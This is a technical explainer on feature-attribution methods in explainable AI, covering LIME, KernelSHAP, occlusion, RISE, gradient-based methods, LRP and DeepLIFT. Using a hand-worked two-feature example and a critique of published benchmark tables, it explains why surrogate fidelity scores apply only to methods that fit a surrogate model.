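# Why explanation methods based on backpropagation have no surrogate fidelity score, and how to compare them fairly

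## How explanation methods produce their scores, with and without a surrogate model

A machine-learning model such as a deep neural network computes each prediction through millions of arithmetic steps, and reading those steps tells a person very little about why the model made a particular prediction. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such predictions. One of its most common products is an attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The features might be income and age in a loan model, pixels in an image classifier, or words in a text classifier.

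Some methods compute an attribution by changing the input many times and watching the output. Others use backpropagation, the same algorithm used in training, to pass a signal from the network's output back to its input. Some methods also fit a surrogate, a simple model that copies the complex one. Researchers can then report surrogate fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's. Comparisons of explanation methods often include this score, but a method without a surrogate has no obvious value to report. Identifying those methods requires looking at how each one computes its attributions.

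### A model, an input and a baseline

Let f be a trained model that maps an input x with d features to a single number, such as the probability of the class "cat". Most methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for absent features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with a case where the cause is absent.

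A function small enough to work by hand will serve for most of the methods:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x1·x2, at the input (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0).

Each feature can keep its value ("on") or drop to the baseline ("off"), so there are four possible inputs. With both features off, f is 0. With only x1 on, f(2, 0) = 2. With only x2 on, f(0, 3) = 0. With both on, f(2, 3) = 8, of which 6 comes from the product x1·x2, which is 0 when either feature is off. How to divide the 6 between the two features is a matter of convention, and much of the disagreement between methods arises because they divide it differently.

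### LIME and KernelSHAP: query the model, then fit a line

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME first describes the input as a row of switches z = (z1, …, zd), each 1 or 0. For text, a switch records whether a word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels keeps its original colours or turns grey. LIME then draws many random settings of the switches, builds the input for each setting, and runs f on it to get the output v(z).

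Each sample gets a weight for its closeness to x, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The last step fits a linear function of the switches,

g(z) = b0 + b1·z1 + … + bd·zd,

by choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(v(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. The coefficients b1 to bd are the attribution, and g is the surrogate. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits on those K alone.

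LIME doesn't need access to the inside of f, so it works as well on a random forest as on a neural network. But it has to query f many times. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest, but around ten minutes for one prediction of Inception, an image network.

The two-feature example has only four settings of the switches, so sampling is unnecessary. With equal weights and no Lasso step, each coefficient is the mean output with the switch on minus the mean output with it off. This gives (2 + 8)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 5 for x1 and (0 + 8)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 3 for x2. The intercept is −1.5. The surrogate returns −1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 6.5 where the model returns 0, 2, 0 and 8. A fidelity score measures this kind of error, which here is 1.5 at every point because no linear function of the switches can reproduce a product.

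The weights affect the result considerably. If every switched-off feature halves a sample's weight, the four points count 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and the same regression on the same outputs gives coefficients (6, 4) and an intercept of −8/3. The neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of changed inputs on which the regression is fitted, is therefore part of what a LIME explanation means.

KernelSHAP keeps the regression, drops the penalty on complexity and replaces the closeness weights. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the weights

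π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)],

where k is the number of switches that are on and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With four features, a setting with one switch on gets a weight of 1/4, a setting with two gets 1/8, and a setting with three gets 1/4 again. LIME would treat the setting with a single feature on as remote from x and mostly ignore it. Here it counts for as much as the setting with a single feature off.

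At k = 0 and k = d the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. This is deliberate, because an infinite weight forces the surrogate to match f exactly at the baseline and at x. The attributions must then add up to f(x) minus the baseline output, a property known as completeness. To avoid computing with infinite weights, Lundberg and Lee remove two unknowns algebraically, while *shapr* (2025), the paper on a software package of that name, mentions using a large constant such as a million.

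With these weights, the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the example, if x1 comes first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds 6; if x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 8. The averages are 5 for x1 and 3 for x2. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once "absent" is defined, Shapley values are the only additive attribution that is complete, gives nothing to missing features, and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution to the model grows.

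So KernelSHAP also returns (5, 3), but with an intercept of 0. Its surrogate is exact when both features are present or both are absent, and off by 3 when only one is present. These scores match those from the equally weighted fit because there are only two features. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes how different weightings of the same least-squares problem produce different known quantities. Equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features rather than over all feature orderings. With three or more features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values generally differ.

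Implementations turn a feature "off" by replacing its value, and they differ in how they choose the replacement. By default, KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from a background dataset and averages the outputs. LIME for tabular data draws a replacement that depends on the original value, for example from a different quantile, which leaves some trace of the feature it is supposed to remove.

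### Occlusion and RISE: query the model, fit nothing

A method can perturb the input without fitting a regression. The simplest perturbation method, occlusion, goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For one image of a dog with a ball, the top prediction was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible.

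Occlusion scores feature i (or patch i) as the output for the full input minus the output with that feature or patch switched off. The user chooses the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried six sizes from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and chose 35×35 as a fair compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In the example, occlusion gives 8 − 0 = 8 for x1 and 8 − 2 = 6 for x2. These scores sum to 14, although the output is 8, because each includes all of the shared 6.

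RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, uses random masks, as LIME does, but averages where LIME regresses. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, records the score of the target class for each, and takes the average of the masks weighted by those scores:

S(i) ≈ Σ f(x ⊙ Mₙ)·Mₙ(i) / (N·E[M]),

where ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel, N is the number of masks and E[M] corrects for how often a pixel stays visible. The result estimates the mean output over the masks that leave pixel i visible. The masks start as small random grids of zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges smoothly and shifts at random, since independent masking of single pixels can make the network's output jump about. Petsiuk and colleagues count RISE among the methods that explain a decision "without using an additional model", and they contrast it with LIME's linear fit.

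If all four settings in the example are equally likely, RISE gives x1 a score of 5, the mean of 2 and 8, and x2 a score of 4, the mean of 0 and 8. RISE doesn't subtract the mean output with the feature off, so a third feature with no effect on f would still score 2.5, the mean of all four outputs. In practice, a RISE map is useful for comparing regions, and the absolute scores mean little.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three independent choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the observations. LIME for images, occlusion and RISE all replace features with fixed values and observe the prediction. They differ only in how they summarise the observations. LIME fits an additive surrogate model, occlusion takes one difference, and RISE takes a mean. Perturbation belongs to the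 removal step and the surrogate to the summary step, so a method can perturb the input without fitting a surrogate.

Covert and colleagues also prove that occlusion's scores are the coefficients of a linear fit that gives weight only to x itself and to the inputs with one feature off, even though running occlusion involves no regression and returns no error. In the example, the three outputs other than the all-off one determine the line −6 + 8·z1 + 6·z2. Three coefficients can fit these three points perfectly whatever f is, so the fit on those points carries no information about quality. At the all-off point, the line gives −6 and the model gives 0.

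### Gradients, at one point or many

The plain gradient scores feature i by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this derivative for every feature, so gradient methods take little compute. Many implementations take the absolute value. For the example, the derivatives are 1 + x2 and x1, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (4, 2).

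Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value. Here it gives (8, 6), the same scores as occlusion, without switching any feature off. The scores match because f is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed, and they would differ for a network with curved responses.

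A gradient at x can also miss an effect altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output rises by 1, yet the slope at 2 is zero and so is the attribution. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

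For the flat function, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. For the two-feature example, the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative for x1 is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5, so its attribution is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The derivative for x2 is 2α, which averages 1, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions sum to 8, and completeness holds in general by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

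SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble, the tendency of a deep network's gradient to fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs. Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random Gaussian noise to the image n times and average the gradient maps:

SGᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ).

The same averaging can be applied to Integrated Gradients or any other gradient method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the smoother map is slightly less local than the plain gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states more precisely that the signed average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of f, and that a variant that averages absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. In the example, the derivatives are linear, so the noise cancels and SmoothGrad returns (4, 2) in expectation.

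### Backward rules other than the gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. For example, a neuron with relevance 10 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator so that a sum near zero does not produce extremely large relevance values.

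DeepLIFT runs the network on both x and a baseline. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. On the flat function above, the input to the max operation moves from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and multiplying ½ by the change of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1.

These rules are closely related to ordinary gradients. Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP is Gradient × Input with the slope of each nonlinearity in the chain rule replaced by its output divided by its input. DeepLIFT has the same form but uses a different substitution. A programmer can compute ε-LRP by overriding the gradient function of the activation units and calling the usual gradient routine.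 However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring can receive different LRP or DeepLIFT attributions. Occlusion gives such networks the same attributions because it uses only their outputs.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks and stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT have no entry for the hand-worked function because it has no convolutional layer and its product term falls outside the standard LRP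 and DeepLIFT rules, which cover weighted sums followed by a nonlinearity.

### Two distinctions, one table

Surveys usually sort attribution methods by whether they perturb inputs or use gradients. For example, Galinkin's *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) classifies LIME and SHAP as perturbation methods and SmoothGrad as a gradient method. It also reports a result that a variant of LIME and SmoothGrad agree on average when they use the same noise. Whether a method fits a surrogate model is a separate distinction. The table classifies methods by both distinctions, with the attributions for the worked example in brackets.

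| | Fits a surrogate | Fits no surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the input and records outputs | LIME with equal weights (5, 3), intercept −1.5; KernelSHAP (5, 3), intercept 0 | Occlusion (8, 6); RISE (5, 4) |
| Backpropagates | None of the methods above | Gradient (4, 2); Gradient × Input (8, 6); Integrated Gradients (5, 3); SmoothGrad (4, 2); LRP; DeepLIFT; Grad-CAM |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also run the model on changed inputs. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients uses points along a path. Both are in the lower row because they collect gradients at these inputs rather than outputs alone.

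The literature also uses "surrogate" in a looser sense that would put nearly every method in the left column. Lundberg and Lee define an additive attribution method as one whose scores can serve as the coefficients of a linear function of the switches, and they include DeepLIFT and LRP. Sarpong and Commey call that function an "explanation surrogate" and extend it to Integrated Gradients. This definition concerns the form of the result, not how a method computes it. In the worked example, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP give the same function, 0 + 5·z1 + 3·z2. KernelSHAP finds it by minimising the gap between the function and the model's outputs over the switch settings, while Integrated Gradients evaluates an integral and never compares a linear function with f.

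The name SHAP also doesn't identify a method's column. KernelSHAP fits a surrogate. The older Shapley sampling method, which Lundberg and Lee list as another way to estimate SHAP values, perturbs the input and averages the differences in the model's output, with no regression. Deep SHAP passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backwards through the network, and GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, so both belong at the lower right of the table. TreeSHAP, which is for models made of decision trees, falls outside the table because it computes Shapley values exactly by a recursion through the branches. If a comparison lists only "SHAP", readers can't tell whether a surrogate was fitted.

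## Why the fidelity score needs a surrogate model

A surrogate fidelity score measures how far the model f is from the surrogate g that an explanation method has fitted to copy it. According to *Beyond Attribution* (2024), a paper on explanations built from high-level concepts, calculating the score requires f, g, the input x, a distribution of changed inputs around x, and a metric for comparing the outputs. LIME produces g and the changed inputs during its regression, so its score takes almost no extra computation. Occlusion, RISE and other methods without a surrogate have no g to compare with f.

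### The usual formulas

As before, z is a setting of the on/off switches, v(z) is the model's output for that setting, and π(z) is the sample's weight. The weighted mean squared error is

MSE = Σ π(z)·(v(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z).

Apart from the division by the total weight, this is the quantity that LIME's regression minimises. Its size depends on the units of the output. An error of 2.25 is trivial for a model that predicts house prices in dollars and enormous for one that predicts probabilities. R² removes the units by dividing by the model's own variation over the same samples:

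R² = 1 − Σ π(z)·(v(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)·(v(z) − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. A value of 1 means that g reproduces every output, and 0 means that g does no better than a constant guess of v̄. R² can be negative if g did not come from an unconstrained fit to those same samples. If the model returns the same output for every sample, the denominator is zero and R² has no value.

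For classifiers, many researchers measure the share of samples on which f and g give the same label. Surrogates made of rules return only labels, so this score suits them. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced one such method, LORE, which fits a small decision tree around the input and extracts a rule from it. The paper compares LORE with LIME on a "hit" score, which checks whether the labels match on the explained input alone, and on fidelity scores that cover other inputs too. LIME's hit score was considerably worse than LORE's on random forests, and LIME's fidelity close to the explained input varied widely between inputs.

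In the worked example, the model's four outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 8, with a mean of 2.5. Their squared distances from the mean are 6.25, 0.25, 6.25 and 30.25, which sum to 43. The equally weighted linear fit misses each point by 1.5, so its squared errors sum to 4 × 2.25 = 9. The mean squared error is 2.25 and R² is 1 − 9/43 = 0.79.

If we label outputs above 4 "yes" and the rest "no", the model's label is "yes" only when both features are on. The same is true of the surrogate, whose outputs are −1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 6.5. All four labels match, although none of the surrogate's outputs equals the model's. If the cut-off is 3 instead, the surrogate's 3.5 becomes a false "yes" and only three of the four labels match. A useless surrogate that always outputs "no" also matches three of the four labels at either cut-off. Label agreement therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a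 constant answer.

### The same surrogate can score 1, 0.58 or −8

A fidelity score also depends on which samples it includes and how much each one counts. Halving a sample's weight for every switched-off feature gave the coefficients (6, 4) and an intercept of −8/3. With those weights, the squared errors sum to 4 and the squared distances from the mean to 30, so R² rises to 0.87 even though the model has not changed. The weights give the all-off point, where this line has its largest error, a quarter of the influence of x.

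With KernelSHAP, the score depends even more on the choice of samples and weights. Its surrogate, 5·z1 + 3·z2, is off by 3 at each of the two points with only one feature on, so R² is 1 − 18/43 = 0.58 if all four points count equally. KernelSHAP's own weights are infinite at the other two points, where the surrogate is exact. If a million replaces infinity, R² is 1 to six decimal places, as it would be for almost any model whose output at x differs from its output at the baseline. On just the two points with one feature on, where the model returns 2 and 0 and the surrogate returns 5 and 3, R² is −8. A table that reports "fidelity of KernelSHAP" without the samples and weights could contain any of these values.

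Most reported scores are also computed on the same samples used to fit the surrogate, which favours the surrogate. A linear function of d switches has d + 1 parameters and can fit d + 1 samples in general position exactly, however the model behaves on other inputs. LIME normally draws thousands of samples, so this bias matters less for a table with ten columns than for an image with hundreds of patches.

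The developers of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warn that a high score may only mean that the generated data were too easy and uniform, or that the weights shrank the area around the input until it was too small to be interesting. For a smooth model and continuous features, a narrower neighbourhood generally makes a linear fit look better, because a curve seen close up is nearly straight. But *s-LIME* (2022) cites earlier work in which LIME's explanations became less stable from run to run as the neighbourhood's width σ decreased. Tuning σ to raise R² may therefore make the explanation less repeatable.

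### What the LIME library returns

LIME's official documentation describes a fitting function that returns the intercept, the feature weights, the surrogate's prediction for the original input and a "score", which is an R². The library therefore computes a surrogate fidelity score for each explanation automatically, but it doesn't show the score. The documented display formats are a list, a bar chart and a web page, and their descriptions mention feature weights, class probabilities and predicted values but not R².

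In *lime tabular*, a copy of the tabular explainer's source code hosted on Hugging Face, the explainer stores the R² in the explanation object as an attribute named `score`, and users have to read that attribute to see it. The option to print more detail is off by default and, according to the documentation, prints the surrogate's local prediction. When a user asks for explanations of several classes, this copy keeps a separate intercept and set of weights for each class but overwrites the score each time, so only the last class's R² remains.

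By default, the library uses ridge regression for the final fit, which shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero, so R² is a little lower than the best a linear function could reach on the same samples. The documentation also doesn't specify whether R² uses the proximity weights. In the worked example, using equal weights instead lowers the score of the (6, 4) fit from 0.87 to 0.74, because its squared errors then sum to 100/9, or about 11.1, against the total of 43.

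### The same attribution without a score

In the worked example, Integrated Gradients gave (5, 3), the same attribution as the equally weighted LIME fit and KernelSHAP. The table compares the four results. The R² and label columns count the four points equally, except that R² for the distance-weighted fit uses that fit's weights. The cut-off for a "yes" is 4.

| Method | Attribution | Intercept | R² | Matching labels |
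|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | (5, 3) | −1.5 | 0.79 | 4 of 4 |
| LIME, weights halved per feature off | (6, 4) | −8/3 | 0.87 | 4 of 4 |
| KernelSHAP | (5, 3) | 0 | 0.58 | 3 of 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | (5, 3) | none | blank | blank |

The last row has no score because Integrated Gradients didn't produce a function whose outputs could be compared with 0, 2, 0 and 8. The blank can't reflect a defect in the attribution, because the first and third rows have the same attribution, (5, 3), and both have scores. Their R² values are 0.79 and 0.58 because their intercepts differ, so an attribution alone doesn't determine a fidelity score. To fill the blank, a researcher would have to add an intercept and choose the samples and weights, none of which Integrated Gradients specifies.

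People ask for the fidelity score mainly with LIME, partly because of what it measures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, points out that LIME's explanation describes the surrogate, so a user also needs to know how accurately the surrogate copies the original model near the input. LIME's coefficients are the surrogate g itself, so they describe it perfectly, and any mismatch between the explanation and the original model f comes from the fit. Integrated Gradients doesn't fit a surrogate, so it can't lose accuracy at that step. It can still mislead, for example if the baseline is badly chosen, but an R² between f and a surrogate would not isolate that problem. A blank fidelity score for Integrated Gradients therefore shouldn't be read as a 0 or a 1.

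### Fidelity in the survey by Bodria and colleagues

*Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023), a widely used comparison of explanation methods for tables, images and text, shows how these blanks arise in practice. The journal version has the same fidelity figures as the first version, posted in February 2021.

The experiments on tables used two standard datasets: adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and german, which concerns credit risk. Each dataset was used to train a logistic regression and two ensembles of decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost. The explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, LORE and Anchor, which searches for a rule that keeps the prediction the same while other features change. The fidelity and faithfulness figures below are means over 50 test records. The faithfulness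 test removes features and checks whether those with high attributions matter more to the output. It applies only to LIME and SHAP, because Anchor and LORE return rules.

| Dataset and model | Fidelity: LIME | SHAP | Anchor | LORE | Faithfulness: LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.613 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.099 | 0.38 |
| adult, XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
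| adult, CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.777 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.077 | 0.44 |
| german, logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.983 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| german, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.982 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| german, CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.670 | 0.620 | 0.981 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

In the results Bodria and colleagues report, five of SHAP's six fidelity values and three of Anchor's are below 0.9, although they write in their commentary that fidelity is above 90% for all the methods.

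The comparison includes no backpropagation methods, largely because of the models it used. XGBoost and CatBoost are built from decision trees, whose output is a series of flat steps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients can't produce a useful explanation. Among the models tested, it would have worked only on logistic regression. Bodria and colleagues list LRP among the methods for tabular data, but they restricted the experiment to the methods researchers most often adopt or extend.

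### How SHAP got a fidelity score

Bodria and colleagues computed fidelity differently for SHAP than for the other methods. They explain in a footnote that SHAP is "not training a local surrogate", so they trained a classifier on the sum of its SHAP values and scored that classifier instead. They ran LinearExplainer on logistic regression, TreeExplainer on XGBoost and KernelExplainer on CatBoost. The footnote is right about the first two, which compute Shapley values directly from the model's structure. But KernelExplainer is KernelSHAP, which does fit a local surrogate, so for the two CatBoost rows they could have compared the surrogate's outputs with the model's.

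The replacement score may also ignore how the method divides the model's output among the features. SHAP values satisfy completeness, so for any record they sum to the model's output minus the average output. If the footnote means the sum over one record's features, the extra classifier received the model's own output, shifted by a constant. A single cut-off in the right place would then recover every label and give a fidelity of 1, whether the method had attributed (8, 0) or (5, 3) to two features, since both sum to 8.

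On this reading, the low scores are weak evidence about the quality of SHAP's attributions. The attributions are especially unlikely to explain the 0.613 for logistic regression, because SHAP values for a linear model require no sampling. The extra classifier, or the way Bodria and colleagues trained it, is a more likely cause. SHAP's lower scores on CatBoost also don't support their suggestion that SHAP may not explain this kind of ensemble well.

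### High fidelity with low faithfulness

On the adult data with CatBoost, LIME had the higher fidelity, 0.96 against 0.777, but SHAP had the higher faithfulness, 0.44 against 0.077. LIME led on fidelity in all six rows of the experiment, and SHAP led on faithfulness in five. The exception was logistic regression on german, where the faithfulness scores of 0.23 and 0.19 have standard deviations of about 0.6, so 50 records are too few to tell which method is more faithful. On adult with CatBoost, the standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.37, so the standard error of each mean is about 0.05, far smaller than the gap of 0.36 between the scores.

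SHAP's fidelity score belongs to an extra classifier, so the reversal partly compares a surrogate with something that isn't one. This makes it weaker evidence than it appears. LIME's two scores don't have this problem. For the same model and dataset, its surrogates agreed closely with CatBoost (0.96), but its attributions had almost no relation to the effect of removing features (0.077).

Those two results are compatible. Bodria and colleagues define fidelity for surrogate methods as a comparison of the two models' predictions on the instances that trained g, which could mean counting matching labels or comparing numerical predictions. If they counted labels, a surrogate with nearly arbitrary coefficients would score high in a neighbourhood where most records fall in one class, just as the constant "no" matched three labels in four. Even a surrogate with a good numerical fit on one set of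 changed records may predict poorly when a removal test replaces features in a different way. We can't tell from the data which explanation applies.

### The image and text comparisons

For images, Bodria and colleagues dropped fidelity and measured quality only by insertion and deletion, which restore or remove pixels in order of their importance in the explanation and track the model's performance. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion. They compared nine methods: LIME, ε-LRP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, RISE and XRAI, which groups the scores of Integrated Gradients into regions. They used 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

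| Method | Insertion: MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet | Deletion: MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.388 | 0.221 | 0.051 |
| ε-LRP | 0.976 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.044 |

Bodria and colleagues rank RISE best overall, followed by Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP. The ranking doesn't separate perturbation methods from backpropagation methods, since RISE and LIME both perturb the image but rank far apart. LIME's standing on ImageNet also depends on the test, since it beats ε-LRP on insertion but loses to it on deletion.

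LIME fits a surrogate for images as it does for tables, so its fidelity score was available here too. A column for that score would have contained one number and eight blanks. The score might also have been high where LIME performed worst. On the small images, the algorithm that divides an image into patches sometimes treated the whole image as one patch, which made the resulting maps useless. A single patch is either on or off, so the surrogate has only two possible inputs, and a straight line passes through any two points. An ordinary linear fit would therefore have an R² of 1 while assigning the same importance to every pixel.

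The text comparison also omits surrogate fidelity. Bodria and colleagues applied insertion and deletion to LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input on three collections of reviews and found small differences. On the SST film reviews, deletion scores ranged from 0.620 for LIME to 0.645 for Integrated Gradients, with standard deviations above 0.2 over 100 texts. These figures can't support a ranking, but they do come from applying the same test to all four methods.

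### Comparisons since 2021

The survey records what researchers did in 2021, and later work doesn't follow one pattern. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes removal tests as common for gradient-based methods and also widely applied to SHAP and LIME. *Beyond Attribution* classifies LIME and KernelSHAP as local surrogates but scores their original versions by deletion. So even a method with a surrogate may be evaluated without a surrogate fidelity score when the comparison needs a different measure.

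Another solution is to restrict the comparison to methods that can have the score. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* presents LEAF, a framework for evaluating explainers that fit a linear model around one input, and tests it on LIME and SHAP. Local fidelity is one of LEAF's metrics. Every explainer within that scope has a fidelity score, provided that "SHAP" means the kernel version.

Two recent comparisons also leave out backpropagation methods, but the need for a surrogate doesn't explain the omission. *ProfileXAI* (2025) compares LIME, SHAP and Anchor, using infidelity to measure fidelity. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the actual change, so it works for Integrated Gradients as easily as for SHAP.

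*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity only for SHAP and LIME, even when the model is a neural network. It gives a separate score for each level of ablation, meaning the removal of features. For the neural network classifier, LIME falls from 0.984 at the first level, 3, to 0.734 at the last, 82, while SHAP falls from 0.839 to 0.735. The two methods' final scores are within 0.001 of each other for every model compared. If the last level removes all the features, the scores should meet because the order of removal no longer matters. This suggests that the scores come from a removal test rather than a measure of surrogate fit. Integrated Gradients could also have supplied an order for removing the neural network's features.

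## The view that fidelity should be reported only for surrogates

Some researchers report a fidelity score only for methods that approximate the model with a simpler one, and leave the table cell blank for the rest. The argument for this is that the score measures the error in fitting the simpler model. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE don't fit one, so a number in the same column would have to describe something else, as SHAP's did in the survey by Bodria and colleagues. On this view, a blank cell means "not applicable".

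The restriction also keeps the score useful. A LIME user who sees a low R² can try more samples, a different neighbourhood or a more flexible surrogate, but none of these fixes is available for Integrated Gradients.

### Matching the metric to the explanation

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) followed such a policy in *Explainability in action*, which compared five methods on four public healthcare datasets. LIME, SHAP and Anchors explained random forests of 100 decision trees. EBM and TabNet are models that supply their own explanations. EBM adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, and TabNet is a neural network that selects features for each record.

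Before running the comparison, Qureshi and colleagues set out which metric applies to which method:

| Metric | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | EBM | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Simplicity (number of features used) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency (agreement with other methods' rankings) | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Robustness (change under slight noise) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
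| Precision and coverage of rules | – | – | yes | – | – |

Supporters of this view argue that a metric has to suit the form of the explanation. A score designed for a list of numbers can be meaningless for an if–then rule, and vice versa. EBM, for example, has no consistency score because its pairwise effects don't fit into a ranking of single features.

The study included no backpropagation methods, so its table doesn't settle how to treat them. Qureshi and colleagues reserve fidelity for "surrogate-style local attributions", which seems to exclude a plain gradient. But they ran SHAP as TreeSHAP, which doesn't fit a surrogate either, so a strict version of the policy would have left SHAP's fidelity cell blank too.

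### Scores that are perfect by construction

Qureshi and colleagues computed fidelity scores for both LIME and TreeSHAP, although TreeSHAP has no fitting step. Their "score fidelity" is the average of 1 − |p − q|, where p is the forest's probability for the explained record and q is the probability reconstructed from the explanation. For LIME, q is the surrogate's output. For TreeSHAP, q is the baseline output plus the sum of the SHAP values. "Decision fidelity" is the share of records for which p and q correspond to the same label.

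| Dataset | Score fidelity: LIME | SHAP | Decision fidelity: LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean births | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.994 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

TreeSHAP satisfies completeness, so its reconstruction always returns the forest's own output. Qureshi and colleagues say that the 1.000 is expected for this pairing and doesn't show that SHAP is superior. The LIME figures are informative. On retinopathy, the surrogate's probability differed from the forest's by 0.168 on average at the record it was fitted to explain, and its label matched the forest's only 54% of the time. Forest probabilities close to 0.5 would explain that combination, since a modest error is then enough to flip the label.

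Integrated Gradients would also get a perfect score, because it satisfies completeness too. Any other attribution with the right total would do the same. In the worked example, where the model's output is 8, the attribution (−100, 108) would score as well as (5, 3). A fidelity score computed only at the explained input therefore checks nothing but completeness, and a table that lists 1.000 for Integrated Gradients beside 0.8 for LIME would be comparing a total that is correct by definition with a measure of how closely a surrogate approximates the model.

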